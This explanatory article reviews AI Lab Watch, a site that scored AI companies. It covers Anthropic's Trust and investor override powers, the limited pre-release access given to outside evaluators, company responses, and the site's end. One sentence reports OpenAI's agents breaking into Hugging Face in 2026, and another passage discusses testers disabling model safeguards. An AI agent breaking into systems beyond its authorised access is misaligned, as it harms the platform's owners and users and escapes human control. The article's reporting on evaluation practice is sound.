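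The clearest use of the site's work outside the forums was on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. An unofficial index of the blog lists two mentions of *AI Lab Watch*, both from 2025. The first, in March, summarised Stein-Perlman's argument about Anthropic's Trust, and the second, in December, only named the site among Lightcone's design work. In March 2025, an EA Forum post about Anthropic's links to effective altruism, which scored 318, also linked to the Trust investigation.

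### Could Anthropic's investors overrule its Trust?

Anthropic has often cited its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a reason to believe it will put safety ahead of profit. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. They can choose and remove a growing share of its board, eventually a majority.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on 27 May 2024, argued that the Trust's powers might mean very little. Stein-Perlman drew on three public accounts of the Trust, including Anthropic's own. They showed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but not how large it had to be. Amazon and Google might own so much of the company that a few investors could easily reach the threshold. Even if they never did, the threat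 could stop the trustees from doing anything that investors disliked.

Anthropic had also not said who the current trustees were, or whether they had filled a board seat they were due to fill in autumn 2023. Stein-Perlman asked it to publish the Trust's legal agreement, or at least let an auditor read it and report back. He objected to the secrecy but didn't insist that the Trust have as much power as possible, since someone might need to step in if it collapsed or abused its position.

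His inference from that secrecy was the weakest part of his argument. He thought that publishing a few percentages would do Anthropic almost no harm unless they made it look bad. A commenter suggested that the details might instead show a strong Trust, which could worry investors who had just watched OpenAI's board fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then take him back. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence, which would be odd if it wanted to hide that independence from investors.

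Another commenter agreed with much of the post but thought "powerless" was a huge overstatement, because a body with limited powers still has some. The commenter saw a less than 5% chance that investors could trivially override the Trust, for instance by a simple majority. Someone else asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Altman. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not make the removal last. The disagreement was partly about the word "powerless", and a milder title would have avoided it but probably drawn fewer readers.

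Anthropic did not publish a reply to the post. One commenter, who had often asked Anthropic staff about the company's commitments, reported that they were not allowed to give anything like an official answer. But Zac Hatfield-Dodds told Stein-Perlman that he expected Anthropic to publish more about its governance.

Some of that information has since come out. When Alexander described the dispute in March 2025, he could link to a definition of the supermajority, which he called complicated. He also gave the other side's arguments, that Anthropic needs some protection against a Trust that goes wrong, and that many shareholders care about AI safety and would be hard to unite against the Trust without good reason. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new trustee, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Anthropic, 2026).

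However, Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of the investors still had what it called a "kill switch". "Powerless" looks too strong for a body that only a supermajority can overrule, but Stein-Perlman had correctly identified the main weakness.

### Were outsiders testing the models?

The day before the Trust post, Stein-Perlman published *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024). He wrote that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did not routinely get access to new models before their release, contrary to what many people in AI safety believed. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since then.

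The companies did invite outsiders to try to make their models misbehave, but this differs from what METR does. Stein-Perlman estimated that an expert on such a red team typically spends about 10 hours with a model, trying whatever comes to mind. A proper evaluation uses a standard set of tests that specialists have spent roughly 10,000 hours developing. It can also hold a company publicly accountable if the testers are free to publish their findings.

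He wanted testers to have deeper access than ordinary users have. For each safeguard, a company should either switch it off for the test or publicly claim that users can't get around it. Otherwise the safeguards might keep testers from finding a dangerous ability that a more determined user would find later.

The post contained a significant mistake. Stein-Perlman had written that the only recent case of sharing a model before release was Google DeepMind's limited arrangement with the UK's AI safety institute. Mary Phuong pointed out that he had overlooked the testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro described in the company's technical report. Several outside groups had used a version of the model for several weeks and could turn its safety filters down or off. Some worked on it full-time, and Google DeepMind paid them. Stein-Perlman apologised and corrected the post. One person reading every company's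 documents was bound to miss some things, and this omission made Google DeepMind look worse than it was.

The effort involved may partly explain why the companies weren't sharing more. Anthropic had said that working with METR took a lot of scientific and engineering support. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman accepted that deep access might be hard to provide, but he couldn't see why basic access would be. He acknowledged, though, that sharing a model early makes leaks more likely.

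A commenter who seemed to have inside knowledge blamed ordinary disorganisation, saying that Anthropic had been rebuilding the system that ran its models and that both organisations were growing so fast that their contacts kept changing. Another commenter had asked someone at an AI company about outside evaluators and heard that they were very slow, and much worse than the company's own staff at finding out what a model could do.

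Outside testing has become more common since then, but access is still a problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. METR was allowed to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, but one critic on LessWrong complained that it could examine only a week of activity and answer seven set questions.

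### Did any company change its behaviour?

A few companies did things that Stein-Perlman had asked for, but in each case there is a good alternative explanation.

The best candidate for an effect of the site is OpenAI's report on GPT-4o. OpenAI had promised to publish a risk level for each type of danger it tracked. When it released the model in May 2024, it said only that none of them was above "medium". Stein-Perlman complained about this repeatedly. OpenAI then added a single overall rating, and he complained that this wasn't what it had promised either. Five days later it published a full report with most of what he wanted. Given the timing, his complaints may have prompted the report, but OpenAI had already committed to publishing such reports, so this one may simply have been late.

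Anthropic gave UK testers some access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, less than a month after the post on external evaluators. That seems too soon for the post to have been the cause. Anthropic also expanded a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in its models, which was on Stein-Perlman's list of requests to the company. But Anthropic had promised such a scheme more than a year earlier, and it said it had already been running an invitation-only one.

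Hatfield-Dodds saw that list two weeks before Stein-Perlman published it. He replied that Anthropic couldn't carry out many of the requests, and that asking for more of something wasn't very useful because the company had usually considered it and settled on the current amount. He also asked how Anthropic should choose among dozens of would-be auditors for outside testing, and whether those auditors could keep its models secure. Stein-Perlman later decided that publishing the list had been a poor use of everyone's attention. He said this kind of direct advice to a receptive company was about 5% of his work.

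Other companies ignored Stein-Perlman. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory entry for the site's newsletter, quotes from an issue titled "xAI's new safety framework is dreadful". He had posted the criticism on LessWrong a week earlier, and xAI had not replied.

OpenAI did back down over a different issue in May 2024. It had threatened to take back departing employees' shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise it, and it dropped the agreements after Vox reported on them and published leaked documents. OpenAI even wrote to Stein-Perlman to confirm that it was releasing former staff from them. But Vox's reporting and the leaked documents are a much more likely cause than anything on AI Lab Watch, which did not have a large audience or any leaked documents.

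The site's best-supported effect on a company is that Anthropic became slightly more open when it answered Stein-Perlman's questions with unpublished information. There is no evidence that this made Anthropic's models any safer.

### The end of the site

The last blog post, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), covered lobbying, which the scorecard had left out. In 2024 Stein-Perlman had been nervous about judging companies on rumours of lobbying, but now he wrote plainly that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had been caught lobbying against part of the European Union's AI Act. He also compared the companies' positions on American laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety bill, while OpenAI opposed it in a letter that he called deceitful. He thought Anthropic's recommendations were better for safety than its competitors', but the company still opposed most regulation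 that went beyond transparency.

The post doesn't mention that the site was about to stop. In a notice on the homepage, Stein-Perlman wrote that he was no longer maintaining the site as of September 2025, and that he might return or hand it to someone else. The final scores differ slightly from those of July. OpenAI's score for misuse prevention, for example, had risen from 5% to 9%, so he was still making changes late that summer.

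He gave no reason, but he had been losing interest for some time. In an undated forum post, he told readers that he was spending much less than half his time on projects like AI Lab Watch and was thinking more about strategy and politics. He didn't want people to assume he was keeping up with the companies. He still thought the work was valuable and that at least one more person should do it full-time. He considered it better, for the right person, than a job at an AI policy think tank.

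By late 2025 Stein-Perlman was working with a team on donation opportunities. His favourite that Giving Tuesday was the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Among ordinary charities, he recommended a few, including METR and The Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies. His profile in November 2026 still listed AI Lab Watch as a previous project, and there is no sign that anyone had taken it over by December.

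### Who scores the companies now?

At the launch, Stein-Perlman predicted that someone would build a simpler scorecard with a credible organisation behind it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, first published about seven months later, in December 2024, is close to what he described. The institute's staff collect evidence, and a panel of outside experts uses it to grade each company. No single person's weights decide the result, but readers can't recalculate it as easily as they could with AI Lab Watch. The July 2026 edition ranked Anthropic first, as Stein-Perlman had.

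The index also takes lobbying into account. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), one of the evidence files, records that Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill. The company had also argued against classifying general-purpose models as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act.

SaferAI's ratings are narrower and concentrate on risk management, such as how a company identifies dangers, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. Safety research counts for much less in these ratings than in Stein-Perlman's July 2025 scorecard, where it earned Anthropic about a third of its points.
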